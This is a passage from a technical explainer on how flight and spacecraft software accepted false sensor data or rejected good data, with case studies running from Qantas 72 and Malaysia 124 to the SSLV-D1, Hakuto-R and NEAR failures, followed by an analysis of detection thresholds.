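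Airbus had classed an uncontrollable pitch-down from a false angle of attack as hazardous, and the ATSB agreed. The 12 serious injuries among the 315 people aboard were consistent with that classification. The fault was also unlikely to cause a crash near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after a 2-second delay, and the computers would have rejected any spike that lasted more than 1 second. The anti pitch-up compensation works only at Mach 0.65 or above with the flaps and landing gear retracted, so it would not realistically activate during a landing approach. When Airbus simulated a false command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

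The A330 and A340 had flown over 28 million hours with only one accident of this kind. That rate is within the limit of one per 10 million hours, and the ATSB judged the design flaw acceptable on this measure. But Airbus had also set itself a stricter target of less than one per billion hours, and the actual rate was about 36 times that.

A single accident is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. By the usual statistical method, it is consistent with a true rate from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million hours. A rate of one in 5 million would exceed the limit for hazardous faults.

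A fleet-wide average can also hide a few bad units. An A330 might fly 4,500 hours a year, so unit 4167 had probably flown fewer than 30,000 hours when it failed for the second time. Singling out the worst unit after the event exaggerates the risk, but passengers on an aircraft carrying that unit clearly faced a higher risk than the fleet average.

Giving a design error a probability is also problematic because the algorithm would accept the false value every time it received two spikes with the right timing. The figure of one in 28 million hours measures how often a unit happened to produce that pattern, and it could have changed with a new batch of units.

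### What Airbus changed

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for this kind of failure. When the fault appeared on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, the crew switched the unit off after only 24 seconds of spikes in its air data, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

Airbus then redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm so that the same sequence could not cause another pitch-down. It also reviewed how the A330 and A340 processed other data from the inertial units and found some minor weaknesses in handling repeated spikes, which mattered only if one of the three units was already out of use. The units' manufacturer modified their self-tests to make them more likely to detect the fault, but it could do little to prevent the spikes themselves without knowing the exact cause.

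The A320 had not needed a new algorithm because its software never held an old angle-of-attack value. Seventeen years after the A330 incident, an A320 also pitched down without a pilot command, and this time the suspected cause was the flight control computer itself.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancun to Newark when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The crew diverted to Tampa.

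The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent, which lasted four to five seconds according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. According to the same notice, the pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

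Airbus (2025) said on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depended on. Its alert to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, described a "vulnerability with the ELAC B hardware fitted with software L104". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). Most of the work was quick. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that newer aircraft needed only a software change, essentially reversing a recent update, which took a few hours at most. Older ones needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated the labour at three hours and 255 dollars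 per aircraft for about 550 aircraft. The worst case it described was an elevator movement that could overstress the aircraft and make continued safe flight impossible.

Regulators and investigators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the emergency order on 8 July, calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB gives a similar account in its record and attributes the concern about the ELAC's software design to a preliminary assessment by Airbus. It has also sent other aircraft parts to their manufacturers for testing and lists the investigation as ongoing.

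The repair was to return to the earlier software, which does not reduce the radiation that reaches the computer. If radiation was the cause, the earlier version presumably handled corrupted data better, and the update had removed or weakened some protection. The incident would then be as much a software design problem as a radiation problem.

### When the data goes wrong after the check

On the Qantas flight, the false values came from outside the flight control computers, so a better check on incoming data could have stopped them. If Airbus is right about the A320, such a check would not have been enough there. For example, a computer could receive an angle of attack of 2.3 degrees, check it and store it in memory. If a particle then flipped the bit that represents 45 degrees, the control software would read 47.3 degrees, even though the inertial unit, the data bus and the check had all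 worked correctly.

The Qantas unit had already shown the same weakness on the sending side, where its range check passed correct Mach numbers and the processor then mixed up the data. A check tests a value only at one moment, so later steps can still corrupt it.

Checking a value again just before use shortens the time in which it can be corrupted unnoticed, but corruption can also occur during the calculation or in its result. Error correction in memory can repair a single flipped bit, though one particle sometimes flips several. Comparing two separately calculated commands can detect errors in more of the process, because a particle that corrupts one channel is unlikely to corrupt the other in the same way.

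The A330's computers waited for a disagreement between their channels to last before acting on it, because the channels often differ briefly for harmless reasons. A corrupted command can move the elevators during that delay, so the design also has to limit how far they can move in that time.

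## How did data from failed inertial units reach autopilots and pilots?

The inertial unit on Qantas flight 72 did not detect that its air data was wrong. On Malaysia Airlines flight 124, three years before the Qantas flight, the unit's software began using a failed accelerometer that it had correctly identified and excluded four years earlier. The autopilot responded to the false readings by pitching the nose up. On a Swedish cargo flight in 2016, the autopilot disconnected when one unit failed, and the captain followed the false data.

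### A Boeing 777 pitches up

Flight 124 left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. Nineteen minutes later, the Boeing 777 was climbing through 36,500 feet on autopilot when its inertial unit suddenly output large acceleration values in all three directions. The crew saw a low airspeed warning, and then the speed display showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time (ATSB, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA*, 2007).

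The nose rose to about 18 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, at up to 10,560 feet per minute, while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the aircraft pitched up again and climbed another 2,000 feet. Further attempts to use it at about 20,000 feet also failed, so the crew flew back to Perth by hand. The ATSB's summary (2007) records no injuries and no damage.

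The false accelerations continued for the rest of the flight, and the unit marked them as valid. When the manufacturer tested the unit afterwards, it output a forward acceleration of about 3.1 g. At that rate an aircraft would gain about 60 knots every second, but flight 124's airspeed had been steady at about 271 knots when the error began.

The flight recorder stored a forward acceleration of only about 1.1 g because the electronics that fed it reduced the value to fit a range of plus or minus 2 g. The recorded value was 2 g lower than the original, as it would be if the number wrapped around and lost the bit representing 2 g. Boeing found that the aircraft's motion matched the larger value.

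### Spare parts inside one unit

The A330 has three separate inertial units. The 777 has a smaller backup unit and one main unit with redundant components. The main unit contains six gyroscopes, six accelerometers, four processors, three power supplies and three pairs of data bus connections. Its designers separated these modules physically and electrically so that a fault in one would not damage another.

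Three accelerometers pointing in suitably different directions can measure acceleration in three dimensions. A fourth lets software detect that one of them is wrong, and a fifth lets it work out which one. With a sixth, the unit can lose one accelerometer and still identify the next to fail. The four left after two failures can still measure the aircraft's motion.

Flight 124's unit therefore had enough good accelerometers throughout. Its groundspeed, latitude and longitude, which the unit calculates from acceleration, also stayed correct. The ATSB concluded that the unit had correct accelerations internally and that the error arose as it prepared its outputs.

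### How the failed accelerometer came back

Accelerometer 5 failed on 13 June 2001. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one could still produce high values. The unit excluded it, and the aircraft's maintenance computer recorded the failure.

However, the unit's software did not read that record at startup. Each time the aircraft's electrical system restarted, the software that chose sensors for the flight control outputs lost the information that accelerometer 5 had failed. This had no visible effect for four years, until accelerometer 6 failed about a second before the pitch-up. The software then excluded number 6 and, in the same step, let number 5 back into the calculation.

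This error was in every version of the unit's software, but other functions suppressed it in version 03. In version 04, released in December 1998, the manufacturer changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. The changed software could reinstate a part after a temporary fault if it detected no further trouble. This can keep good hardware in use, but accelerometer 5 had failed permanently. The unit on flight 124 had been running version 07 since January 2005.

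Two failed accelerometers were not enough to cause an upset. The manufacturer's records showed four other units of this type with two failures, and none had reportedly sent false data. Their failed accelerometers had apparently not produced such high values.

### Why certification tests missed the sequence

Before certification, Boeing and the unit's manufacturer tested every feature of its navigation software against the design requirements. To expose the error, a test would have needed four things in order:

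1. One accelerometer fails and gives a high output.
2. The unit excludes it.
3. Someone switches the unit off and on again.
4. A second accelerometer fails while the first still gives a high output.

The requirements did not describe this sequence, so no test included it. In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway suggest that engineers might have thought the sequence too unlikely to examine in detail, but they call this an assumption.

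The unit restarted whenever someone powered the aircraft down, so one that stayed in service after its first failure would almost certainly restart many times. There were also few enough accelerometer failure combinations for a computer to test automatically. Six accelerometers give 30 ordered pairs of first and second failures. If each can fail either to zero or to a high value, and the unit either restarts between failures or does not, there are 240 cases. Adding gyroscopes and processors would multiply that number. It was harder to recognise that a restart could change how the software handled a later fault.

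The manufacturer removed the error in version 08. This time its tests included making several internal parts fail, switching the power off and on, and checking all the outputs.

### A comparison that analysis had found unnecessary

The 777's primary flight computers checked some of the main inertial unit's data against the backup unit, which has its own four gyroscopes and four accelerometers. They compared the two units' accelerations using mid-value selection, Boeing's form of median selection. This limited the false values before the flight control calculations used them, and the ATSB found that it had prevented a more severe upset.

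Boeing originally included this function to reduce the effect of abnormal outputs from the main unit. Analysis and testing during development indicated that such outputs could not occur, so the function no longer seemed necessary, but Boeing kept it. The analysis was wrong about the main unit, but the comparison did not depend on that analysis because it needed only a second measurement of the same motion.

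Johnson and Holloway say the mid-value selection happened inside the inertial unit, while the ATSB says it happened in the primary flight computers. The ATSB's account fits the evidence better because the unit had already sent the false accelerations to other systems.

The protection worked better with the autopilot off than with it on. The captain reported no further control difficulties after the autopilot was off, even though the acceleration data were still wrong. When the crew re-engaged the autopilot, it upset the aircraft. Airlines had also been allowed to fly the 777 with the backup unit out of service, but Boeing advised them against this eight days after the incident.

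### Back to version 03

On 29 April 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered operators of certain 777s to replace version 03 of the software with version 06 or 07. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 777 Airplanes* (2005) explains that version 03 could show pilots a wrong heading. The FAA did not know that versions 06 and 07 could both use data from failed sensors.

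On 29 August, four weeks after flight 124, an emergency directive reversed this order. Operators of all 777s had to install version 03 within 72 hours and could not load any other version. Because version 03 brought back the heading defect, they also had to add instructions about it to the flight manual. In November, Boeing offered version 08 as another way to comply.

The FAA was choosing between two known defects. Pilots could prepare for a wrong heading but had little chance of anticipating false accelerations that might lead to loss of control. The earlier order did not cause the Malaysia Airlines incident, because that aircraft already had version 07 when the FAA issued the order.

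### Did fault tolerance hide the danger?

Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, use flight 124 to argue that fault-tolerant software can create a hazard by masking failures. A redundant system keeps working after a part fails, so its operator can put off the repair. More parts may then fail without visible effect. When too few working parts remain, the crew faces a problem that their training and checklists do not cover, because designers expected the system to prevent it.

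Boeing provided an "unreliable airspeed" checklist for its other aircraft but not for the 777, whose inertial unit was supposed to switch automatically to good data. The crew of flight 124 therefore had no procedure for contradictory speed warnings. The attitude displays and standby instruments were correct, but the crew did not know which indications to trust.

The pilots also had trouble with the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. The captain pressed its disconnect switches but left its arming switches on, so it could re-engage automatically. It did, and added thrust in response to a false low-speed indication.

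The rules for repairing the unit depended on which of two messages it produced. The first failure in a group of parts, such as the accelerometers, produced a maintenance message that engineers could read on the ground. A second failure in the same group produced a status message in the cockpit, and the airline then had three days to replace the unit. Boeing held that a unit with only a maintenance message had lost a spare but still met its performance requirements, so airlines could decide when to remove it "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

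That reasoning is sound if the software always excludes the failed parts, but it did not on flight 124. The three-day rule could not help either, because accelerometer 6 failed only about a second before the upset. The cockpit message arrived too late for anyone to act on it.

The maintenance message also showed little about how much redundancy remained. After accelerometer 5 failed, a processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Each was the first failure in its group, so in the summer of 2005 the unit still produced the same message with three failed parts as it had with one.

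Deferring repair also makes a second failure much more likely. Suppose each accelerometer fails on average once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). With five still working, the chance that another fails is about 1 in 560 over three days of heavy use (about 36 flight hours), but about 55% over four years at 4,000 hours a year.

Maintenance staff could read the message, but the rules did not require them to act on it, so the failure was only partly "masked". Replacing the unit after the 2001 failure would have prevented this incident, but the software error would have remained on other 777s. Johnson and Holloway do not argue against redundancy, and they point out that the backup unit helped limit the upset. Their case is strongest on the information given to people, because a message could have distinguished one failed part from three without reducing redundancy.

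### A false pitch-up over northern Sweden

On 8 January 2016, West Air Sweden flight 294, a Bombardier CRJ200 operated by West Atlantic Sweden, was carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø. Its two pilots were discussing the approach while cruising at 33,000 feet on a moonless night. The aircraft hit the ground upside down 80 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and both pilots died.

The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK) reconstructed the flight in *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016). The aircraft had two inertial units. Unit 1 supplied the captain's attitude display and the flight recorder, and unit 2 supplied the co-pilot's display. A standby instrument showed attitude independently of both units.

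At 00:19:20 the pitch angle from unit 1 began to rise from 1 degree, soon at about 6 degrees per second, although the aircraft was still flying level. The unit's continuous self-test accepted the false angle, and the unit sent it flagged as valid. If the unit had flagged it as failed, the captain's display would have replaced the attitude picture with a red "ATT" warning.

SHK thought the self-test might have missed the error because a single gyroscope had produced a rate within the unit's limits. An airliner can pitch at 6 degrees per second, so a range check would have accepted that rate. Inertial units add up rates over time to calculate angles, so the false rate made the error in the pitch angle grow. Once the aircraft began to turn, the roll and heading also became wrong, because the unit needs the correct pitch to calculate them.

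Investigators never found what had gone wrong inside the unit. They did not recover its memory, and the manufacturer's tests could not reproduce the recorded data. Bombardier expected fewer than 5.7 undetected failures per million flight hours from units of this type, so the aircraft's safety depended partly on a comparison between the two displays and on the pilots' response to it.

### A warning that lasted three seconds

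Each display compared its own pitch, roll, heading, altitude and airspeed with the other's. If the pitch angles differed by more than 4 degrees for 0.7 seconds, an amber "PIT" caution flashed on both displays. A text message and a chime followed at least a second later. With only two values, the comparison could not show which display was wrong.

A separate function, called declutter, removed secondary information, including the PIT caution, when a display showed an extreme attitude. It activated when pitch was above 30 degrees or below -20 degrees, or when roll exceeded 65 degrees. The display then showed red arrows, called chevrons, pointing in the direction the pilot should move the nose.

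The following sequence combines recorded data for the captain's display with a simulation of the co-pilot's, which SHK assumed was working normally.

| Seconds after the error began | Captain's display | Co-pilot's display |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 15° nose-up, PIT caution | Level, PIT caution |
| 4 to 5 | More than 30° nose-up, chevrons pointing down, no caution | Close to level, PIT caution |
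| 13 | Chevrons still pointing down, no caution | 20° nose-down, chevrons pointing up, no caution |

SHK calculated that the caution flashed at most four times on the captain's display. After that, the display showed only the false attitude and a strong instruction to push the nose down. About 13 seconds after the error began, the two displays were giving opposite instructions and neither showed that they disagreed.

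The pilots' training may have made this harder to recognise. In the simulator the airline used, the PIT caution stayed visible at extreme attitudes. The programmed fault also changed the pitch by only 8 degrees per minute, while the false pitch on flight 294 rose 45 times faster. A crew in the simulator would have had about three minutes between the caution and the chevrons.

### How the crew responded

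The captain, who was flying, exclaimed in surprise after two seconds. The autopilot disconnected a second later, probably because the commands to its two pitch servos differed. The disconnection gave the aircraft some protection from the false data, and the aircraft stayed level until the elevators moved.

They moved nose-down almost at once. Someone held the trim switch on the captain's control wheel for much of the next 19 seconds, which moved the horizontal tail in the same direction. SHK concluded that the captain was probably reacting to the false attitude. Pilots learn to trust their instruments when they cannot see a horizon, and the cockpit lighting probably made the dark sky outside even harder to see.

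The push made the vertical acceleration negative, lifting the pilots against their belts and throwing loose objects around the cockpit. Low oil pressure then set off another alarm. The co-pilot called "Come up" and then "Turn right", while the captain asked for help. After 17 seconds the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed, and by 23 seconds recovery was unlikely. Neither pilot mentioned the standby instrument.

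SHK attributed the accident to "insufficient operational prerequisites for the management of a failure in a redundant system". The airline had no standard calls for pilots to make when the autopilot disconnected automatically or the displays disagreed. SHK recommended such calls throughout commercial aviation. It also asked regulators in Europe, Canada and the United States to ensure that displays keep relevant cautions visible at extreme attitudes.

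Keeping the PIT caution visible might have helped, but probably not enough on its own. It apparently stayed on the co-pilot's display for about eight seconds after disappearing from the captain's, and neither pilot identified the fault in that time. Standard calls could have prompted them to compare all three attitude instruments, two of which were presumably correct.

An Avro RJ100 lost one inertial unit while approaching Zurich in July 2011, according to *Safety recommendation no. 458* (2012) from the STSB, the Swiss accident investigators. The crew did not use the remaining systems properly, and at times their control of the aircraft was no longer assured.

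### What other data on board could have shown

The 777 had already recorded that accelerometer 5 had failed, so its software needed only to read that record at start-up. The false outputs also conflicted with the correct accelerations inside the unit and with the backup's measurements. Even without these comparisons, a forward acceleration of 3.1 g was implausible at a steady airspeed.

The CRJ200 had no earlier record of a fault, and its two units simply disagreed. Other measurements could still have shown which one was wrong. With the wings level and no strong vertical wind, an aircraft's pitch angle $\theta$ is the sum of its angle of attack $\alpha$ and the angle at which it is climbing, $\gamma$:

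$$\theta = \alpha + \gamma$$

Two seconds into the event, unit 1 indicated a pitch of about 15 degrees, but the angle of attack had not changed. If that pitch had been correct, the aircraft would have been climbing at an angle of about 14 degrees. At its groundspeed of 422 knots, it would have gained more than 10,000 feet per minute, yet its altitude was steady.

After the accident, SHK used the same relationship to calculate the true pitch from airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. It also calculated pitch from the forward acceleration, subtracting the part caused by changes in airspeed to leave the part caused by gravity. The two results largely agreed. SHK warned that the first method could be wrong by a few degrees at large bank angles, but the false pitch was soon wrong by more than 25 degrees.

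Software would have had to work much faster than the investigators, because the captain began pushing after about three seconds. Vertical acceleration could have provided an early test. If an aircraft pitches up at a rate $\omega$ while its angle of attack stays constant, its path must curve upward at the same rate, which requires an extra acceleration of

$$a = V\omega$$

where $V$ is its speed and $\omega$ is in radians per second. At 422 knots and 6 degrees per second, this is about 23 metres per second squared, or 2.3 g. The pilots would have felt more than three times their normal weight. The aircraft was flying steadily, so its accelerometers contradicted the gyroscope almost from the start.

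Such a check would need allowances for turbulence, banked turns and sensor delays. The CRJ200's flight control computers already received both air data and inertial data, but the displays compared the two pitch angles only with each other.

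## When have checks rejected good data?

On the Malaysian and Swedish flights, the checks let false inertial data through. A tighter check is less likely to do this but more likely to reject a correct measurement. Engineers call rejecting good data a **false alarm** and failing to catch a real fault a **missed detection**. Because checks rejected data from working sensors, India lost two satellites, a Japanese company lost a Moon lander, and a NASA spacecraft reached an asteroid 13 months late.

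### Six accelerometers and one shock

India's space agency, ISRO, first flew its Small Satellite Launch Vehicle (SSLV) on 7 August 2022. The rocket has three solid-fuel stages and a small liquid-fuel stage, the Velocity Trimming Module, which corrects any speed error left by the solid stages. On that flight it carried an Earth observation satellite and a small student-built satellite, both bound for a circular orbit at 356 kilometres.

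Its inertial unit held six gyroscopes and six accelerometers in one vibration-isolated package. This was more than navigation needed, as on the Boeing 777, so the software could compare the accelerometers and exclude any that disagreed with the rest.

ISRO's *Summary of Failure Analysis of SSLV-D1 Mission & Recommendations for SSLV-D2* (2023) traces the failure to second-stage separation. An expanding bellows sheared the rivets that held the stages together and pushed the stages apart. The shock from such an event usually lasts about 2 milliseconds, but this one lasted 2 to 3, and vibration then continued for more than 10. The disturbance was stronger than engineers had expected or tested for on the ground, and it saturated all six accelerometers.

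The accelerometers could give different wrong readings even though they were in the same package and underwent nearly the same motion, because the unit sampled its data every 20 milliseconds and they saturated at different instants within that interval. In an invented example, the vibration swings between +50 g and -50 g and each sensor can measure up to 30 g in either direction. One sensor may then read +30 g and its neighbour -30 g, a difference of 60 g, although neither is broken.

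After the disagreement had stayed above its limit for 2 seconds, the software declared the accelerometers faulty and started "salvage mode", a fallback meant to reach some stable orbit after a failure. Telemetry shows that all six accelerometers worked normally from the end of the vibration until the end of the mission, but the software never used them again.

The vibration lasted milliseconds, so it alone does not explain a disagreement that lasted 2 seconds. Smoothing likely explains the difference, because ISRO's corrections included changing a moving average in the fault logic. If software averages the last 100 samples, which span 2 seconds, a single difference of 60 g raises the average by 0.6 g. The average stays that high until the bad sample drops out of the window 2 seconds later.

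The pattern of readings also suggested the sensors were not broken. Six accelerometers are very unlikely to fail independently at the same moment, and this moment coincided with stage separation. A fault in a shared power supply could disable all six together, but their readings would not then start agreeing again. ISRO had designed the logic to isolate any number of accelerometers, so it could leave the rocket with none.

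Frontline's *First SSLV flight fails to put satellites in correct orbit* describes an earlier account by ISRO's chairman, S. Somanath, in which he mentioned an anomaly in only one accelerometer. He thought that a persistence time of three seconds instead of two would have prevented the rejection. According to the later summary, the disagreement would have fallen back within its limit if the software had waited longer, which broadly supports his view.

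### Why the last stage never fired

A rocket normally steers in closed loop. Its computer calculates the rocket's velocity from the accelerometers, compares it with the required velocity and adjusts the course. In salvage mode the SSLV steered in open loop, following a stored timetable without feedback. The third stage ignited on schedule, but the computer had no measurement of speed, and gyroscope errors could make the rocket's attitude wrong.

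When the third stage burned out, the rocket was about 56 metres per second short of the required 7,693. The shortfall was less than 1% and came from small deficits in all the solid stages. The trimming module existed to correct such errors. A former ISRO scientist told Frontline that it could make up as much as 172 metres per second. Seradata reports that the module was due to burn for 20 seconds, starting 653 seconds after launch.

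Salvage mode skipped this burn and released the satellites after the third stage. The designers had reasoned that firing the module could sometimes make the orbit worse, for example when the computer lacks the rocket's speed or exact attitude and so cannot calculate how long to burn or in which direction. That caution makes sense when the accelerometers have really failed, but on this flight they were working and could have measured the missing speed.

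The effect of the shortfall is easy to estimate. For a nearly circular orbit of radius $r$ and speed $v$, a small loss of speed $\Delta v$ lowers the opposite side of the orbit by about

$$\Delta h \approx \frac{4r\,\Delta v}{v}$$

For an orbit with a radius of 6,734 kilometres, a loss of 56 metres per second lowers the lowest point by about 196 kilometres, to an altitude of 160 kilometres. The satellites' orbit dipped to 76 kilometres. The lost speed accounts for about 70% of the drop, and errors in height or direction at release must account for the rest. ISRO also blamed a loss of pointing accuracy. The satellites re-entered the atmosphere almost immediately.

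Before the next flight, ISRO changed the rocket, the check and the fallback:

- A clamp band with springs, which ISRO already used to separate the third stage, replaced the bellows because it causes less shock.
- Engineers redesigned the equipment and satellite decks to reduce their response to vibration.
- They reset the limits on disagreement, using data from ground tests and the flight, and changed the logic to allow for brief shocks.
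- If several sensors appear to fail, the software now waits longer before it starts salvage mode.
- If the inertial sensors do fail, the rocket continues in closed loop using NavIC, India's satellite navigation system.
- If NavIC data is also missing for more than 10 seconds, the rocket steers in open loop, but the trimming module fires to raise the orbit to a minimum height.

The inertial unit on the first flight already contained a NavIC receiver, which the software used to correct navigation errors. The rocket therefore had a second source of velocity data, but its salvage mode did not use it.

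### A crater rim on the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023. The lander calculated its altitude from its inertial unit and also measured it with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, the two values converged during the early descent. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres.

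The rangefinder measured the change correctly. The inertial unit could not detect it because inertial units measure only the vehicle's own motion. The lander had not suddenly risen, so its inertial altitude continued to fall smoothly.

ispace (2023) analysed the flight data and found that the difference between the rangefinder's altitude and the computed altitude had exceeded what the software allowed. The software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright and as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres up when its computed altitude reached zero.

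At 1 metre per second, the lander would have needed about 83 minutes to descend the remaining 5 kilometres. It ran out of propellant long before then and fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 metres per second. A fall from that height in lunar gravity would end at about 127 metres per second.

The 3-kilometre cliff explains only part of the 5-kilometre error. After the software rejected the rangefinder, it had no altitude measurement to correct the inertial estimate. The rest of the error may have come from drift in that estimate, lower ground further inside the crater, or both.

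Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had included the filter "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The filter worked only if the ground was fairly level, which was a reasonable assumption for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. After the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas to offer its customers more. Its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. Ariane 5's engineers had made a similar mistake by keeping software whose limits suited an older rocket's trajectory.

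The US company Draper had developed the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

Schiaparelli's software kept using the altimeter after a similar disagreement, and that lander also crashed, because its computed attitude was wrong. On either lander, the disagreement alone was not enough to identify the faulty source. On Hakuto-R, the rangefinder's later readings could have helped identify it. After the jump, a working rangefinder over level ground would have shown the altitude falling at the same rate as the inertial estimate, which a broken one would be unlikely to do.

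ispace was right to plan for a failed rangefinder. Its second lander made a hard landing in June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced this to an anomaly in the laser rangefinder. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025), company officials called it a hardware failure and said the software changes made after the first crash had worked.

### An engine start that looked like a fault

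On 20 December 1998, NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to begin matching speed with the asteroid Eros. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the spacecraft, set up a review board. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, by board members Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), found that a safety limit had been too low. The software monitored sideways acceleration during a burn, because a large value could mean the spacecraft was being pushed off course. It took 100 accelerometer readings a second, averaged them in groups of four and stopped the burn if an average exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared. The engine's start probably caused a jolt of more than 0.15 metres per second squared.

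The jolt was real but harmless. The propulsion module was attached to the rest of the spacecraft at only one end, so when the engine started, the structure flexed and shook the accelerometers.

The engine had fired once before, in July 1997, and produced a similar jolt that stayed below the limit. In *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, Santo (2002), NEAR's system engineer, recalls that the team could not explain the spike and took it for a measurement error. Santo thinks the earlier burn was lucky not to abort, since the spacecraft was then 10% heavier.

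The extra mass was probably not the only reason. A force that would accelerate a rigid body at 0.15 metres per second squared would still accelerate one 10% heavier at about 0.14, which is over the limit. The timing of the averages may also have mattered. If a jolt of 0.3 metres per second squared lasts for two readings and both fall in one group of four, the average is 0.15 and the burn stops. If they are split between two groups, each average is 0.075 and the burn continues.

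NEAR lost control of its attitude after the aborted burn because the commands that ran next lacked one to return attitude control from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the spacecraft without using fuel. The spacecraft was out of contact for 27 hours, and its thrusters fired thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. The abort itself should have been a minor setback, since NEAR was supposed to enter a safe mode and wait, and controllers had already uploaded a backup burn for the next day.

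Engineers had tested the commands for this burn on a simulator that could execute them, but had not simulated an abort. When they simulated one afterwards, every run showed the effect of the missing command. Hoffman and colleagues thought that without this error NEAR could probably have entered orbit in January 1999 as planned. They could not fully explain why the spacecraft took so long to recover.

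Another limit was also set too low. When a reaction wheel reached its maximum speed, the software rejected the correct reading as invalid and calculated the spacecraft's momentum as if that wheel were stationary. The calculated momentum briefly appeared safe, so the software cancelled the thrusters' 30-minute warm-up and then restarted it. This delayed the first attempt to slow the wheels by 7 minutes.

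According to *NEAR Mission Design*, by Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar, engineers raised the acceleration limits and the replacement burn on 3 January 1999 ran without aborting. NEAR reached Eros in February 2000, but it could not have done so if it had lost another 15 kilograms of fuel.

Hoffman and colleagues thought the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the brief engine start, or at least used a higher limit or more averaging then. The stricter limit would still apply for the rest of the burn. They also noted that the limit was a stored parameter, and wanted engineers to review and test parameters as carefully as code.

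### How long should software wait?

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. Suppose that random noise pushes a single sample past its limit with probability $p$, and that each sample is independent of the others. The probability that $k$ given samples in a row all exceed the limit is

$$P = p^k$$

The table uses a $p$ of 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 samples, the number in a ten-minute flight at the SSLV's interval of 20 milliseconds.

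| Samples required in a row | Chance for one set of samples | False alarms expected per flight | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.00003 | 0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.00000000003 | 0.10 seconds |

This causes a delay of $k$ samples. If the sensor has failed, the software may keep using false data for that long. It may also miss a fault that comes and goes, as on Qantas flight 72. If a faulty sensor exceeds the limit in 90% of its samples, the chance that ten given consecutive samples all exceed it is only 35%. Raising the limit also prevents some false alarms but lets larger errors through.

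How long to wait depends on the harm that each kind of error can do. If one of the SSLV's six accelerometers had really failed and was wrong by 10 metres per second squared, averaging it with the other five for an extra second would have added a velocity error of about 1.7 metres per second. That would change the height of the orbit by about 6 kilometres, which is minor compared with losing the satellites. On the Swedish cargo flight, by contrast, the captain began pushing the nose down after about three seconds, so waiting an extra second would have used up much of the time available to prevent that.

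On a rocket that carries astronauts, a missed detection can kill the crew, and a false alarm can end a mission that would have succeeded. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology* (Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to bound the probability of each error for NASA's Space Launch System. The method includes the software that screens out corrupt sensor data before the abort logic uses it. NASA developed the method to help estimate the chances of losing the crew or the mission. *Optimization of Second Fault Detection Thresholds to Maximize Mission Probability of Success* deals with the same rocket's inertial navigation system, which has to survive one sensor fault and detect a second.

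### One shock, many bad samples

The formula $p^k$ works only if the samples are independent. A shock breaks that assumption because it can push every sample past the limit for as long as it lasts. Let $s$ be the probability that a flight includes a shock longer than $k$ samples, and $N$ the number of samples in the flight. The chance of a false alarm is then roughly

$$P \approx s + Np^k$$

as long as both terms are small. If one flight in 100 has such a shock, requiring three samples in a row gives 0.01 + 0.00003. Requiring five makes the second term negligible but leaves the first at 0.01, unless five samples last longer than the shock. Engineers therefore need to know how long real shocks last on their vehicle, which they can learn only from tests, flights or a good model.

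Extra sensors do not solve the problem either, because a shock that reaches all six accelerometers can push them past their limits in the same sample during a single flight. If the six were independent, with the same $p$, this would happen only once in $10^{18}$ samples.

Smoothing also makes samples dependent on one another. In the earlier moving-average example, one bad sample made 100 consecutive averages too high. That sample alone would satisfy a rule that required 50 high averages in a row, even though such a rule seems extremely cautious.

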